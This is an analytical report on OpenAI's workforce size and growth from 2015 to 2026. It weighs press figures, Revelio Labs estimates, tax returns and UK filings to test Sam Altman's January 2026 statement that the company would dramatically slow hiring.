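# OpenAI's workforce before and after Sam Altman's January 2026 statement on slower hiring

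## OpenAI's staff numbers and how outsiders know them

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco and best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and four years later created a for-profit arm to help pay for the rising cost of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Since a reorganisation in 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). By early 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and in March the company reported revenue of $2 billion a month. Its chief executive is Sam Altman.

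On 26 January 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" its growth in staff, because AI lets fewer people do more. Two months later the Financial Times reported a plan to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, an increase of 78%. The two seem to conflict. Perhaps the company changed its mind, or perhaps Altman meant something narrower by slower growth than most listeners assumed. Determining which requires knowing how many people worked at OpenAI at different times, and those numbers are hard to find.

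### Headcount and growth

Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. Net growth is the change in headcount over a period, or the number of people who joined minus the number who left. Attrition is the number who left, so a company with high attrition can hire all year without growing. Analysts usually express attrition as a rate, dividing the number of people who left over twelve months by the average headcount for that period.

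Growth can also be measured in two ways, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Absolute growth is the net number of people a company adds in a period, and percentage growth is that number as a share of the headcount at the start. For example, if a company with 1,000 employees hires 600 people in a year and loses 100, it ends with 1,500, so its absolute growth is 500 and its percentage growth is 50%. If it hires 800 the next year and loses 200, it ends with 2,100. Its absolute growth has risen to 600, but its percentage growth has fallen to 40%. The chief executive could truthfully tell staff that growth had slowed, even though the company hired more people than the year before.

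An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, instead of giving a single answer. Codex is OpenAI's agent, first built for programming and later extended to other office work. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than triple the number at the start of the year. A token is a piece of text or code, often a word or part of one, and the number of tokens a model produces (its output tokens) is a common measure of how much people use it. The API price is what an outside customer pays to run a model through OpenAI's programming interface, and it can be used to estimate the dollar value of employees' use of the company's own models.

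### Where the numbers come from

Only OpenAI has the payroll, so a statement from the company is in principle the best evidence of its headcount. But executives tend to mention a round number in an interview or a staff meeting, without giving its date or saying whether it includes interns, contractors and the staff of newly bought companies. As a private company, OpenAI has no general duty to publish its headcount, and it can release a number when it is flattering.

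Leaks to newspapers fill some of the gaps, but a leaked figure may be a target rather than a count. The figure of 8,000 employees reported in March, for example, was a target that the company could miss, raise or drop. Other outlets also repeat leaked numbers without their dates. A count from March can still circulate in the autumn, when a company growing at OpenAI's pace may have added a thousand people or more.

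Official filings come out later and cover less, but there are legal penalties for getting them wrong. American nonprofits file a yearly tax return, the Form 990, which includes the number of employees. The form is useful for OpenAI's first years but much less so after 2019, because it covers only the organisation that files it and by then staff could work for the for-profit arm. Lawsuits occasionally produce a sworn figure for a precise date, but only when the number matters to the case.

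The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are about as solid as outside evidence on OpenAI's staff numbers gets. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports from them that the subsidiary employed a monthly average of 110 people during 2025. But that figure covers only one country and didn't reach the press until October 2026. Because the subsidiary grew quickly during 2025, the average also understates how many people it employed at the end of the year. By April 2026 roughly 200 people worked for OpenAI in London, and the company had just leased an office there with room for 544. Outsiders can't work out the number of employees from staff costs either. The subsidiary's staff costs rose from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025, but £168 million of the 2025 total was share-based pay, which can change with the company's valuation even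 if the number of employees doesn't.

The remaining kind of evidence is the profile-based estimate, a headcount that an outside firm infers from online career profiles of the sort people post on LinkedIn. Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, publishes one for OpenAI. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* sets out the steps:

1. Software matches the many ways in which people write an employer's name to a single company, and by default adds subsidiaries to their parent.
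2. Each profile then receives a weight, to make up for people who have no profile. If 90% of American engineers have one, every engineer whom Revelio finds counts as 1.1 people; if only a quarter of German nurses do, each nurse counts as four.
3. Because people are slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, a model predicts the recent arrivals and departures that have yet to show up.

This method is especially useful because it gives a quarterly number for companies that disclose nothing. Its faults matter more for unusual companies than for typical ones. Revelio calculates the weights by occupation and country, so an accountant at OpenAI gets the same weight as an accountant at an American supermarket chain, even if nearly everyone at OpenAI has a profile and the count needs no correction.

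Revelio also counts OpenAI's job postings, which reflect the company's own actions more directly because OpenAI writes them. New postings averaged 245 a month in 2025 and 456 a month in the first half of 2026. Postings are only loose evidence that OpenAI intends to hire because, as Revelio notes, a single posting may represent several openings or none.

### Ten thousand employees or 4,500

These sources differ widely on how many people OpenAI employed in mid-2026. Revelio lists 10,021 employees in June 2026 under the name "OpenAI Foundation", and has a separate entry for "OpenAI OpCo" with 464 employees as of December 2025. The Information, a technology news site, puts the company's staff at "roughly 4,500" on a page with its chart of OpenAI's leaders, last updated on 16 July 2026.

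The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit at the top of the group, and Revelio adds subsidiaries to their parent, so its figure of 10,021 almost certainly is meant to cover all of OpenAI. Revelio files the entry under "Financial Services", however, which raises doubts about its matching. The separate count of 464 seems to be a stray fragment, perhaps people whose profiles name the operating company. Whether or not the larger figure already includes them, they are too few to change the total much.

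That leaves a gap of about 5,500 people, and there was already a gap in 2023. News reports put OpenAI's staff at about 770 that November, when the board briefly dismissed Altman and most employees threatened to leave, while Revelio's figure for the end of that year is more than 3,000.

| Date | Revelio Labs | Press figure | Revelio as a multiple of press |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 3,124 | about 770 (November) | 4.1 |
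| March 2026 | 8,532 | about 4,500 | 1.9 |
| June–July 2026 | 10,021 | roughly 4,500 | 2.2 |

One possible cause is that the press figure is out of date. The Information gives neither a source nor a date for its 4,500, which is the same number the Financial Times printed in March. The Information may have updated its chart of more than 30 executives without updating the staff count beside it. If OpenAI had been hiring at an even pace towards 8,000, it would have passed 6,000 by the middle of July. The 4,500 is therefore probably out of date, and it is safer to treat it as a count for early 2026. But this cannot explain most of the gap. Revelio's July figure would still be some 4,000 people too high, and an outdated press figure in 2026 cannot explain a fourfold difference in 2023.

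Contractors are a better candidate, because Revelio Labs' *FAQs* state that its headcounts include contingent workers (contractors and temporary staff), whom companies leave out of their annual reports and who outnumber employees at many firms. Revelio is therefore trying to measure a larger group than the people on OpenAI's payroll, but how much larger is unknown because there is no reliable public count of OpenAI's contractors.

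Revelio's treatment of acquisitions would also raise its 2023 figure for OpenAI. When one company buys another, Revelio adds the purchased company's staff to the buyer's headcount for earlier years too, to avoid an artificial jump. Revelio gives the example of Amazon, whose figures for 2008 to 2016 include the employees of Whole Foods, a grocery chain that Amazon bought in 2017. Under the same rule, OpenAI's 2023 figure would include the staff of every firm it has bought since. But those firms would have needed more than 2,300 employees between them in 2023 to explain the whole excess, which is hard to believe because OpenAI has mostly bought start-ups.

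False profiles may also inflate Revelio's count. Anyone can name OpenAI as an employer, including users of its software, freelancers who once labelled data for a supplier, and impostors. Revelio describes corrections for missing profiles and late updates, but mentions none for false ones. Some details of its data look odd for a company like OpenAI. It counts 427 employees in South Asia, where it estimates median pay at $13,000 a year, and 102 in sub-Saharan Africa. It counts 682 in Northern Europe, which presumably includes Britain, Ireland and the Nordic countries, compared with about 200 in London two months earlier. Its median salary for Northern Europe is $125,000, while the average at the British subsidiary in 2025 was roughly £794,000 before share awards, according to Ingham. These details don't prove that the profiles are false, because Revelio's salaries are themselves model estimates,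 a few very large salaries can pull an average far above the median, and OpenAI has staff in Northern Europe outside London. Dubious profiles in distant countries can also explain only part of the gap between Revelio's figure and 4,500, since it places 7,457 employees in North America alone.

Revelio's weights probably also add to the count. Revelio gives 1.1 as an example weight for American engineers. At that weight, a payroll of 4,500 people who all had profiles would be counted as 4,950. Reaching 10,021 would take an average weight of 2.2, which is implausibly high for office workers in California.

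Two of the causes are documented. Revelio counts contractors, and it merges subsidiaries retroactively. The press figure is also probably out of date. False profiles are a plausible but unproven cause, and nobody outside Revelio can say how many of the thousands of extra people in its count come from each cause. The figure of 4,500 is a much better estimate of how many employees OpenAI had in early 2026, because two news organisations with sources inside the company have published it and Revelio's method is known to include people who are not OpenAI employees.

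The error in Revelio's figures varies over time, so its growth rates are wrong too. Between late 2023 and March 2026, the press figures rose almost sixfold, while Revelio's rose 2.7-fold. Revelio's figures still provide weak evidence about the direction of hiring. By its count, OpenAI added 1,037 people in the last quarter of 2025, 1,082 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1,489 in the second, which does not suggest a dramatic slowdown. But the figures for the newest quarters depend most heavily on predicted arrivals and departures, and a rise in contractors or in false profiles would produce the same pattern.

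### The stock market filing

A much better source may be coming. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, that it had "recently" submitted a confidential S-1. An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, before it sells shares to the public. The Straits Times dated the filing to 8 June, but OpenAI did not say when it filed. When a filing is confidential, the SEC reviews a draft while the company's finances and risks stay out of public view. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) explains that this step does not commit a company to a listing. OpenAI made the same point and warned that "it may be a while".

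SEC rules require the public version to describe the company's workforce, including the number of people it employs, wherever that is material to understanding the business, as it plainly would be for OpenAI. Investors would get a count of employees at a stated date, and the company would be legally liable for its accuracy. The count would probably leave out contractors or list them separately, so it might settle much of the disagreement with Revelio.

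OpenAI does not appear to have published an S-1 by early December 2026, and its timetable for going public has slipped. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman ruled out 2026 the following month. In an interview, he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given concerns about AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. A company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so an official headcount might not be available until shortly before the listing.

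## Growth from a small laboratory to several thousand employees, 2015 to January 2026

OpenAI has not published an official count of its employees, so accounts of its earlier growth rely on a few company announcements, one useful tax return, remarks by people who worked there, and press reports. Most of these figures are roughly consistent. OpenAI took about three years to reach 100 employees, and by late 2025 it was adding more than 150 a month.

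### The research laboratory, 2015 to 2022

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) named nine researchers and engineers, including Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs. In an interview for Sequoia Capital, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman remembered "14 of us or something" in the first office in 2016, looking at whiteboards and discussing what to work on. The group had no product, and the founders never planned to sell to consumers or companies, according to *Joining OpenAI at 10*, which Fidji Simo wrote four months after she arrived to run the company's applications business.

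Good researchers were expensive even then. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's tax returns, lists about $6.7 million in salaries for 2016, including $1.9 million for Sutskever.

OpenAI's tax return for 2018 reports 113 employees, according to the copy in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. That total includes everyone who received a wage during the year, even interns and people who had since left, so the number working there on any one day was probably lower. This is consistent with the size of the for-profit arm that OpenAI (2019) announced in March 2019, which had around 100 people and employed most of the staff. They worked on AI capabilities, safety or policy. The announcement mentioned no sales or support teams, because OpenAI was still concentrating on research and had no commercial products.

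OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 lists only 11 people because most of the staff were by then in the for-profit arm. The next usable figures are from January 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and they conflict. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) put the staff at around 300, while a mid-2024 Observer article reported that Altman gave a figure of 375 in January 2023.

Altman's figure is probably closer. By September 2024 OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees, 80% of whom had started after ChatGPT's release. The other 20%, about 340 people, were already there at the release, so the staff then must have been larger than 300. The 80% is rounded, so this check is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI had about 350 employees just before ChatGPT came out.

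The budget helps explain why growth was slow for a laboratory with OpenAI's ambitions. Kahn saw documents that projected spending of $416 million on computing and data in 2022, against $89 million on staff, excluding share options. OpenAI also had few customers to support, with projected revenue of just under $30 million for the year. It had sold access to its models through its programming interface since 2020, but Altman told the Sequoia audience that copywriting services were about the only real businesses he could remember anyone building on the first version.

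### From ChatGPT to a large company

ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days, which surprised OpenAI's executives. Soon afterward, in January 2023, Microsoft expanded its partnership with OpenAI in a deal worth as much as $10 billion, which gave OpenAI money to hire people.

OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription early in 2023 and a version for businesses that August. Fortune (2023) said the business version had better security and privacy features and described it as part of a push for revenue. Large companies expect a supplier to have salespeople, support staff, security specialists and lawyers, and a laboratory of 350 researchers and engineers would have had few of them. In 2023 OpenAI also opened its first foreign office, in London, and offices in Dublin and Tokyo followed.

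The headcount for November 2023 is unusually precise because of the staff revolt over Altman's dismissal. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), also gave the total as 770. It had obtained a copy of the letter but could not verify every signature. The two reports may have taken the figure from the same source, but OpenAI's staff were in a position to know it.

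OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees by September 2024, according to *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), a New York Times article republished by The Star and based on interviews with more than 20 current and former employees and board members. Annual revenue had passed $2 billion, twice what the company had forecast for 2024 in the documents Kahn saw. ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, double the number nine months earlier.

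With its senior hires that year, OpenAI was building the management of a large technology company more or less from scratch. Sarah Friar, formerly chief executive of Nextdoor, became chief financial officer, and Kevin Weil, a former senior vice president of product at Twitter, became chief product officer. Chris Lehane, who had worked in the Clinton White House and at Airbnb, took over global policy. Two former Facebook staff, Ben Nimmo and Joaquin Candela, joined to work on disinformation and on the risks of AI.

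OpenAI was also losing many of the people who had built the laboratory. Only three of the 13 people the Times counted as founders remained, and one was on leave. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team on the long-term safety of AI, both left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". John Schulman, the co-founder who took over their work, resigned in August. So although OpenAI hired safety staff in 2024, net growth is a poor guide to whether it had more experienced safety researchers at the end of the year than at the start.

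Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote that the staff grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 in his time there (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). By the end of 2025 the company had roughly 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal article on financial data OpenAI had shown to investors (summarised in Fortune, 2026).

The Information's chart of OpenAI's leaders, updated on 26 November 2025, puts the company's workforce at "more than 3,000". This is true but imprecise. If OpenAI grew steadily from 3,000 people in June to 4,000 at the end of December, it would have had about 3,800 by late November. The chart probably repeats a count from the summer, as its July 2026 version seems to repeat one from March.

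Altman gave one explanation for OpenAI's growth in the Sequoia interview in the first half of 2025. He said that companies often get bigger without doing more, and end up with "40 people in every meeting" and fights over tiny parts of the product. His remedy was to keep teams small and take on more projects. On this view, headcount depends on how many things a company is trying to do, and OpenAI was trying to build better models, turn ChatGPT into a platform, sell to businesses, put up data centres and design devices. Altman also said that AI was already writing "meaningful code" at OpenAI, but he did not present this as a reason to hire fewer people.

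By December 2025, growth in users was probably a weaker reason for hiring than before. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, four times as many as in September 2024, while the staff had grown about 2.4-fold. Consumer software has always needed far more computers than people to serve each additional user, so this difference is not evidence that AI was doing employees' work.

### Who the employees were, and how many came from acquisitions

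No reliable source breaks OpenAI's staff down by function. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025), a page by a software vendor, lists 2,659 employees in July 2025, including 1,480 in engineering, 225 in marketing and product, 212 in human resources, and 107 in sales and support. But it also gives the number of engineers as 650 and lists 5,012 employees in New York, almost twice its total for the whole company.

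Some of Unify's numbers are plausible. Its count of 84 people in London is close to what the British subsidiary's accounts suggest, since the monthly average for 2025 was 110 and the office was growing. Engineers also probably made up more than half of the staff in mid-2025. I would not trust the smaller categories, though a company recruiting this fast could well have many people in human resources.

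Acquisitions brought in specialists but probably added few people overall. The best-known example is io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, which OpenAI bought in 2025 for about $6.5 billion in shares. Io had around 55 people, according to press reports at the time, which is about as many as OpenAI's workforce grew by every ten days in late 2025. OpenAI bought several other start-ups before 2026 and has not published how many staff joined through those deals, but only a large number of deals the size of io would account for much of the increase.

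### Headcount and growth rates

The table below leaves out profile-based estimates and figures with no traceable source. "Recollection" means someone gave the number from memory, sometimes years later.

| Date | Headcount | Source | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 9, plus 2 co-chairs | OpenAI | Company announcement |
| 2016 | about 14 | Sequoia Capital | Altman's recollection |
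| 2018 | 113 over the year | Siviq | Tax return |
| March 2019 | around 100 | OpenAI | Company announcement, for-profit arm only |
| January 2023 | 375 | Observer | Statement by Altman |
| January 2023 | around 300 | Kahn | Press report |
| November 2023 | 770 | The Irish Times | Press report |
| September 2024 | more than 1,700 | The Star | Press report |
| June 2025 | about 3,000 | Willison | French-Owen's recollection |
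| November 2025 | more than 3,000 | The Information | Press report, probably out of date |
| End of 2025 | roughly 4,000 | Fortune | Press report on investor data |

The best end point for calculating growth rates is the count of about 4,500 employees from March 2026, just after this period. The Financial Times attributed that count to two people with direct knowledge, according to Tetley (2026).

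People added per month is the change in headcount divided by the number of months. Annualised growth is the percentage by which the staff would grow in a year at the same pace. It equals the ratio of the later headcount to the earlier one, raised to the power of 12 over the number of months, minus 1. For example, OpenAI grew from 3,000 to 4,500 people in the nine months between June 2025 and March 2026, adding 1,500 ÷ 9, or about 167, people a month. Its annualised growth was (4,500 ÷ 3,000)^(12/9) − 1, or about 72%.

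| Period | Change in headcount | Months | Added per month | Annualised growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to January 2023 | 100 to 375 | 46 | 6 | 41% |
| January to November 2023 | 375 to 770 | 10 | 40 | 137% |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | 770 to 1,700 | 10 | 93 | 159% |
| September 2024 to June 2025 | 1,700 to 3,000 | 9 | 144 | 113% |
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 3,000 to 4,500 | 9 | 167 | 72% |

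OpenAI added more people per month in each period than in the one before, but its percentage growth peaked in 2024 and then fell by more than half. If Altman meant percentage growth when he talked about slower growth in January 2026, he was describing a slowdown that had begun more than a year earlier.

French-Owen's figure of 3,000 is the least reliable here because he was giving a round number from memory, but leaving it out doesn't change the pattern. OpenAI grew from 1,700 people in September 2024 to 4,500 in March 2026, an average gain of 156 a month and an annual growth rate of 91%. It added more people per month than in the ten months before September 2024, but its percentage growth rate was much lower.

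OpenAI's larger size could explain the fall in percentage growth without any effect from AI. Growth of 159% a year is possible for a company of 770 people but very hard to sustain for a larger one. Linear interpolation between the June and March counts suggests that OpenAI had about 4,200 employees when Altman spoke in late January. At 159% a year, it would have had almost 11,000 a year later.

### French-Owen's account of rapid growth

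French-Owen, an engineer on the team that built Codex in a seven-week sprint, published his essay in July 2025, three weeks after leaving OpenAI. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he had no particular grievance and said he wanted a new beginning. That makes him a more useful witness than most people who write about a former employer, although an engineer sees only part of a company this size.

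After about 13 months, he had been at OpenAI longer than about 70% of his colleagues. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that four in five employees had joined within the previous two years.

French-Owen wrote, "Of course, everything breaks when you scale that quickly," and Tangermann used the line as a subheading in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*. French-Owen was referring to how people communicate, who reports to whom, how teams release products, how managers organise staff, and how the company hires. His essay admires OpenAI in many places and describes an organisation whose habits had not caught up with its size, so the headline's "pure chaos" goes further than he did.

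French-Owen described OpenAI's shared codebase as large and very uneven in quality. It contained both libraries written by Google veterans to handle huge numbers of users and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their PhDs. Several teams had written their own tools for the same job. Such inconsistency is to be expected when a company hires hundreds of engineers from different places and gives them a lot of freedom before agreeing on common standards.

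Many of those engineers came from Meta. French-Owen described a "very significant" pipeline from Meta to OpenAI, in a passage quoted by *Calvin’s reflections on OpenAI*. He thought most of the infrastructure engineers he had seen arrive from Meta were strong. He also compared OpenAI to early Meta, citing OpenAI's hugely popular consumer product, immature infrastructure and desire to move fast.

His numbers also allow a very rough estimate of attrition. If 30% of 3,000 employees had been there at least as long as he had, about 900 people remained from when he joined. If OpenAI had 1,000 employees in May 2024, about 100 of them, or 10%, had left 13 months later. But a straight line between the press counts of November 2023 and September 2024 gives about 1,300 employees in May 2024. In that case, about 400 of them, or 30%, had left, and the staff had grown 2.3-fold during his time there rather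 than tripling. Either way, OpenAI hired more people than it added to its total staff.

### Competition for staff in 2025

By the time French-Owen's essay appeared, Meta was trying to hire leading AI researchers for a new laboratory, and OpenAI was one of its main targets. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an obvious interest in making a competitor look desperate, but companies did make very large offers. According to Wilkins at the technology site Futurism, companies across the industry offered individual experts hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and occasionally more than a billion. These offers went to a tiny number of people, but they raised what everyone else thought they could ask for.

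OpenAI responded mainly with stock-based pay, which averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. This was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to the Wall Street Journal article republished as Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. The gap was smaller relative to revenue. Stock-based pay was 46.2% of revenue at OpenAI, compared with 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Facebook before their listings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

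The typical employee may have received less than the average stock grant of $1.5 million, since a few very large awards to senior researchers would raise the average. OpenAI also gave one-off bonuses to selected researchers and engineers in August 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. Across 4,000 people, the average still comes to $6 billion a year for the company, before salaries.

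OpenAI also changed when new employees receive their shares. Technology companies usually hand over a share award in stages, known as vesting, and the standard wait before the first stage is 12 months. Anyone who leaves or loses their job before then gets nothing. OpenAI cut this to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the wait, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Musk's AI company, xAI, had made a similar change in the summer.

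Simo told staff that the change was meant to encourage recruits to take risks. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, explains that under the old rule new employees might worry about being let go before their first shares arrived. This may well be true, but the change is also an obvious recruiting tool, because someone who leaves a rival often gives up shares there and is more likely to move if the replacement shares start arriving at once. But a new employee can now leave OpenAI after a few months and keep some shares. Hiring the wrong person also costs more, because the company can no longer dismiss them in the first six months without giving them any equity.

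Each additional employee was therefore very expensive, which gave OpenAI a reason to hire selectively whether or not AI was making its staff more productive. Yet its financial plans did not obviously assume a hiring slowdown. The investor documents showed stock-based pay rising by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to Particle.news. At $1.5 million each, that would cover 2,000 more employees a year, or 167 a month, the same pace as in late 2025. OpenAI could also have been planning to hire fewer people and pay them more, and the two possibilities can't be separated using the published figures.

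## Altman's January 2026 statement on slower hiring

Altman made the statement on Monday, 26 January 2026, in a live-streamed town hall where developers, founders and students questioned him for about an hour. The topics ranged from the price of AI models to biosecurity and computers in kindergartens, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the recording, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026). Gairola's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* (2026) reported that one question was whether AI had changed how OpenAI hires and interviews people.

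*Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI was planning to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do much more with fewer people. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* (Tangermann) includes more of his answer. Altman said it would be a mistake to "hire super aggressively", suddenly find that AI could do a lot of the work, and then have a "very uncomfortable conversation". OpenAI would instead "hire more slowly but keep hiring".

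Altman also described a new kind of engineering interview. He warned that companies slow to adopt AI would eventually lose to "a fully AI company", which he pictured as a rack of computer chips with no staff, and conceded that the warning sounded self-serving from the head of OpenAI. He did not say how many people OpenAI would hire, when the slowdown would begin, or what hiring pace he was comparing it with.

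### The argument for hiring more slowly

Altman's reasoning depends on four premises, the last of which he left unstated:

1. AI lets each employee get more done.
2. This gain will keep growing.
3. Letting people go later would cost more than hiring fewer people now.
4. The amount of work will not grow fast enough to use up the gain.

The number of people a company needs is the amount of work divided by the output per employee. If work grows by a fraction w in a year and output per employee grows by a fraction g, the company needs to change its headcount by (1 + w) ÷ (1 + g) − 1. For example, if the work doubles and each employee gets 50% more done, it needs 2 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or 33%, more people. The company still has to grow, but it should hire more slowly than it would without AI.

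Altman's evidence at the town hall for higher output per employee came from programming. He said that in the new interview, candidates would finish in 10 to 20 minutes a task that one person could not have done in two weeks a year earlier. But OpenAI chose that task to suit AI, and engineers also spend time deciding what to build, checking it and talking to colleagues. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, work that took 100 hours would take 64. The engineer's output would rise by 56%, which is still a very large gain for one year.

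National statistics are not much help in judging OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a February survey of thousands of executives in four countries, nearly 90% of whom said AI had not affected employment at their companies in the previous three years. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, used data up to March 2026 and also found no significant changes in unemployment length or the mix of occupations among Americans in jobs highly exposed to AI. But both findings are about employment, so they don't show whether companies got more done with the same number of people. OpenAI's staff also had earlier and freer access to AI tools than almost anyone else.

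A study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more relevant to Altman's plan. Brynjolfsson found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, while employment of most experienced workers held steady or grew. This pattern is consistent with companies responding to AI by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing staff.

Altman predicted at the town hall that by the end of 2026, someone with a good idea and $100 to $1,000 of computing could create software that would once have taken teams of people a year. He also expected models as capable as GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest, to cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027.

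The models did improve quickly. At Stripe's annual conference in late April, Altman told Patrick Collison, the payments company's chief executive, that models had crossed some threshold around the turn of the year, especially in coding (*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, 2026). Collison saw signs of this in Stripe's numbers, including a "parabolic rise" in the creation of new firms, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. But Altman said Codex was only about 10% of the way to where he wanted it for work other than coding. So by spring the case for hiring fewer engineers was stronger than the case for hiring fewer salespeople or lawyers.

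Layoffs damage morale and make recruiting harder, and OpenAI had just made them more expensive by ending the wait for new employees' first shares. Other companies were already making the kind of layoffs Altman wanted to avoid. In April, Snap announced that it would lay off about 1,000 people, or 16% of its staff, and cited AI.

But a fast-growing company that has hired too many people can usually stop hiring for a while. OpenAI's staff was growing by about 72% a year when Altman spoke. If the work was growing at that rate and AI raised output per employee by 30% a year, OpenAI would need 32% more people each year. If it hired 72% more by mistake, it could stop adding people for about a year while the work caught up. Some employees also quit. French-Owen's figures imply that between 10% and 30% of OpenAI's staff left in about a year, or roughly 400 to 1,250 people at its size in January. The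 risk of layoffs is therefore a weak reason for a dramatic slowdown, unless Altman expected output per employee to rise faster than the work.

Understaffed teams release their products later, which was a disadvantage for OpenAI because it was competing with Google, Anthropic and Meta. Altman did not mention this drawback of hiring too few people in his answer.

The unstated premise about the amount of work is the hardest to defend, partly because Altman argued against something close to it at the same event. The town hall's first question was about the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes software cheaper, people may want so much more of it that demand for engineers rises. Altman expected this. He said that demand for software showed no sign of slowing and that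 far more people would be creating it. In April he told Collison, "The world needs so much more code than currently gets written."

If the same is true inside OpenAI, better tools could lead it to hire more people. If AI halves the number of engineers each project needs, but OpenAI starts three times as many projects, it needs 50% more engineers. Altman had described a similar approach in 2025, with small teams and more projects. OpenAI was also adding new kinds of work. Altman told Collison that, besides doing research and selling products, it now had to build a huge "token factory" to supply the world with AI. He said that running this new business did not suit his management style, so he would have to change that style, hire a few great people, or build an AI to manage the business for him.

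OpenAI can use only so many more staff, even if the world's need for software is almost unlimited. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so hiring more of them achieves little when chips are scarce. Altman recalled that training GPT-3 took most of OpenAI's computing power at the time. Money and managers' attention are limited too. Although Altman did not say so at the town hall, a narrower version of his argument can therefore still hold, in which the work keeps growing but some other shortage stops OpenAI from using many more people to do it.

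### What slower growth could mean

Altman's statement could mean at least three things. OpenAI might add fewer people each month, its headcount might grow by a smaller percentage, or it might end up smaller than it would have been without AI.

The first two can be checked against headcount. OpenAI had about 4,200 employees in late January and had recently been adding about 167 a month. At that pace it would have about 6,200 a year later. If it instead kept growing by 72% a year, it would have about 7,200.

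| Headcount in late January 2027 | Fewer people added per month | Lower percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 6,200 | Yes | Yes |
| About 6,200 to 7,200 | No | Yes |
| Above about 7,200 | No | No |

These thresholds are approximate because the earlier pace depends partly on French-Owen's recollection. They are also generous to Altman, who promised a dramatic slowdown. At half its earlier pace, OpenAI would have only about 5,200 employees. The plan for around 8,000 by the end of 2026, which Futurism summarised from the Financial Times report in March, would exceed both thresholds a month early.

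Headcount cannot show whether OpenAI is smaller than it would otherwise have been. A company with 8,000 employees might have had 10,000 without AI, or 7,000. The best evidence would be a hiring plan from before January 2026 that managers later cut because AI agents could do some of the work. It would count against this reading if OpenAI kept or enlarged its earlier plans, or if managers cut them only to save money, because Altman's claim was about AI. This reading is the safest for Altman and the hardest to check because few outsiders see such documents.

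Most listeners would have taken "hire more slowly" to mean that OpenAI would add fewer people each month, which is the most natural reading. Percentage growth had been falling since 2024, so a further fall would hardly have been news. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reported the slowdown as the first that OpenAI had planned. But Altman's reason, that fewer people could do much more, fits at least as well with OpenAI hiring fewer people than it otherwise would have. He may not have had a precise measure in mind.

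### Reactions to the statement

Some reports accepted Altman's explanation without question. Gairola wrote that AI was letting companies produce more with smaller teams, and that this had led OpenAI to hire more slowly.

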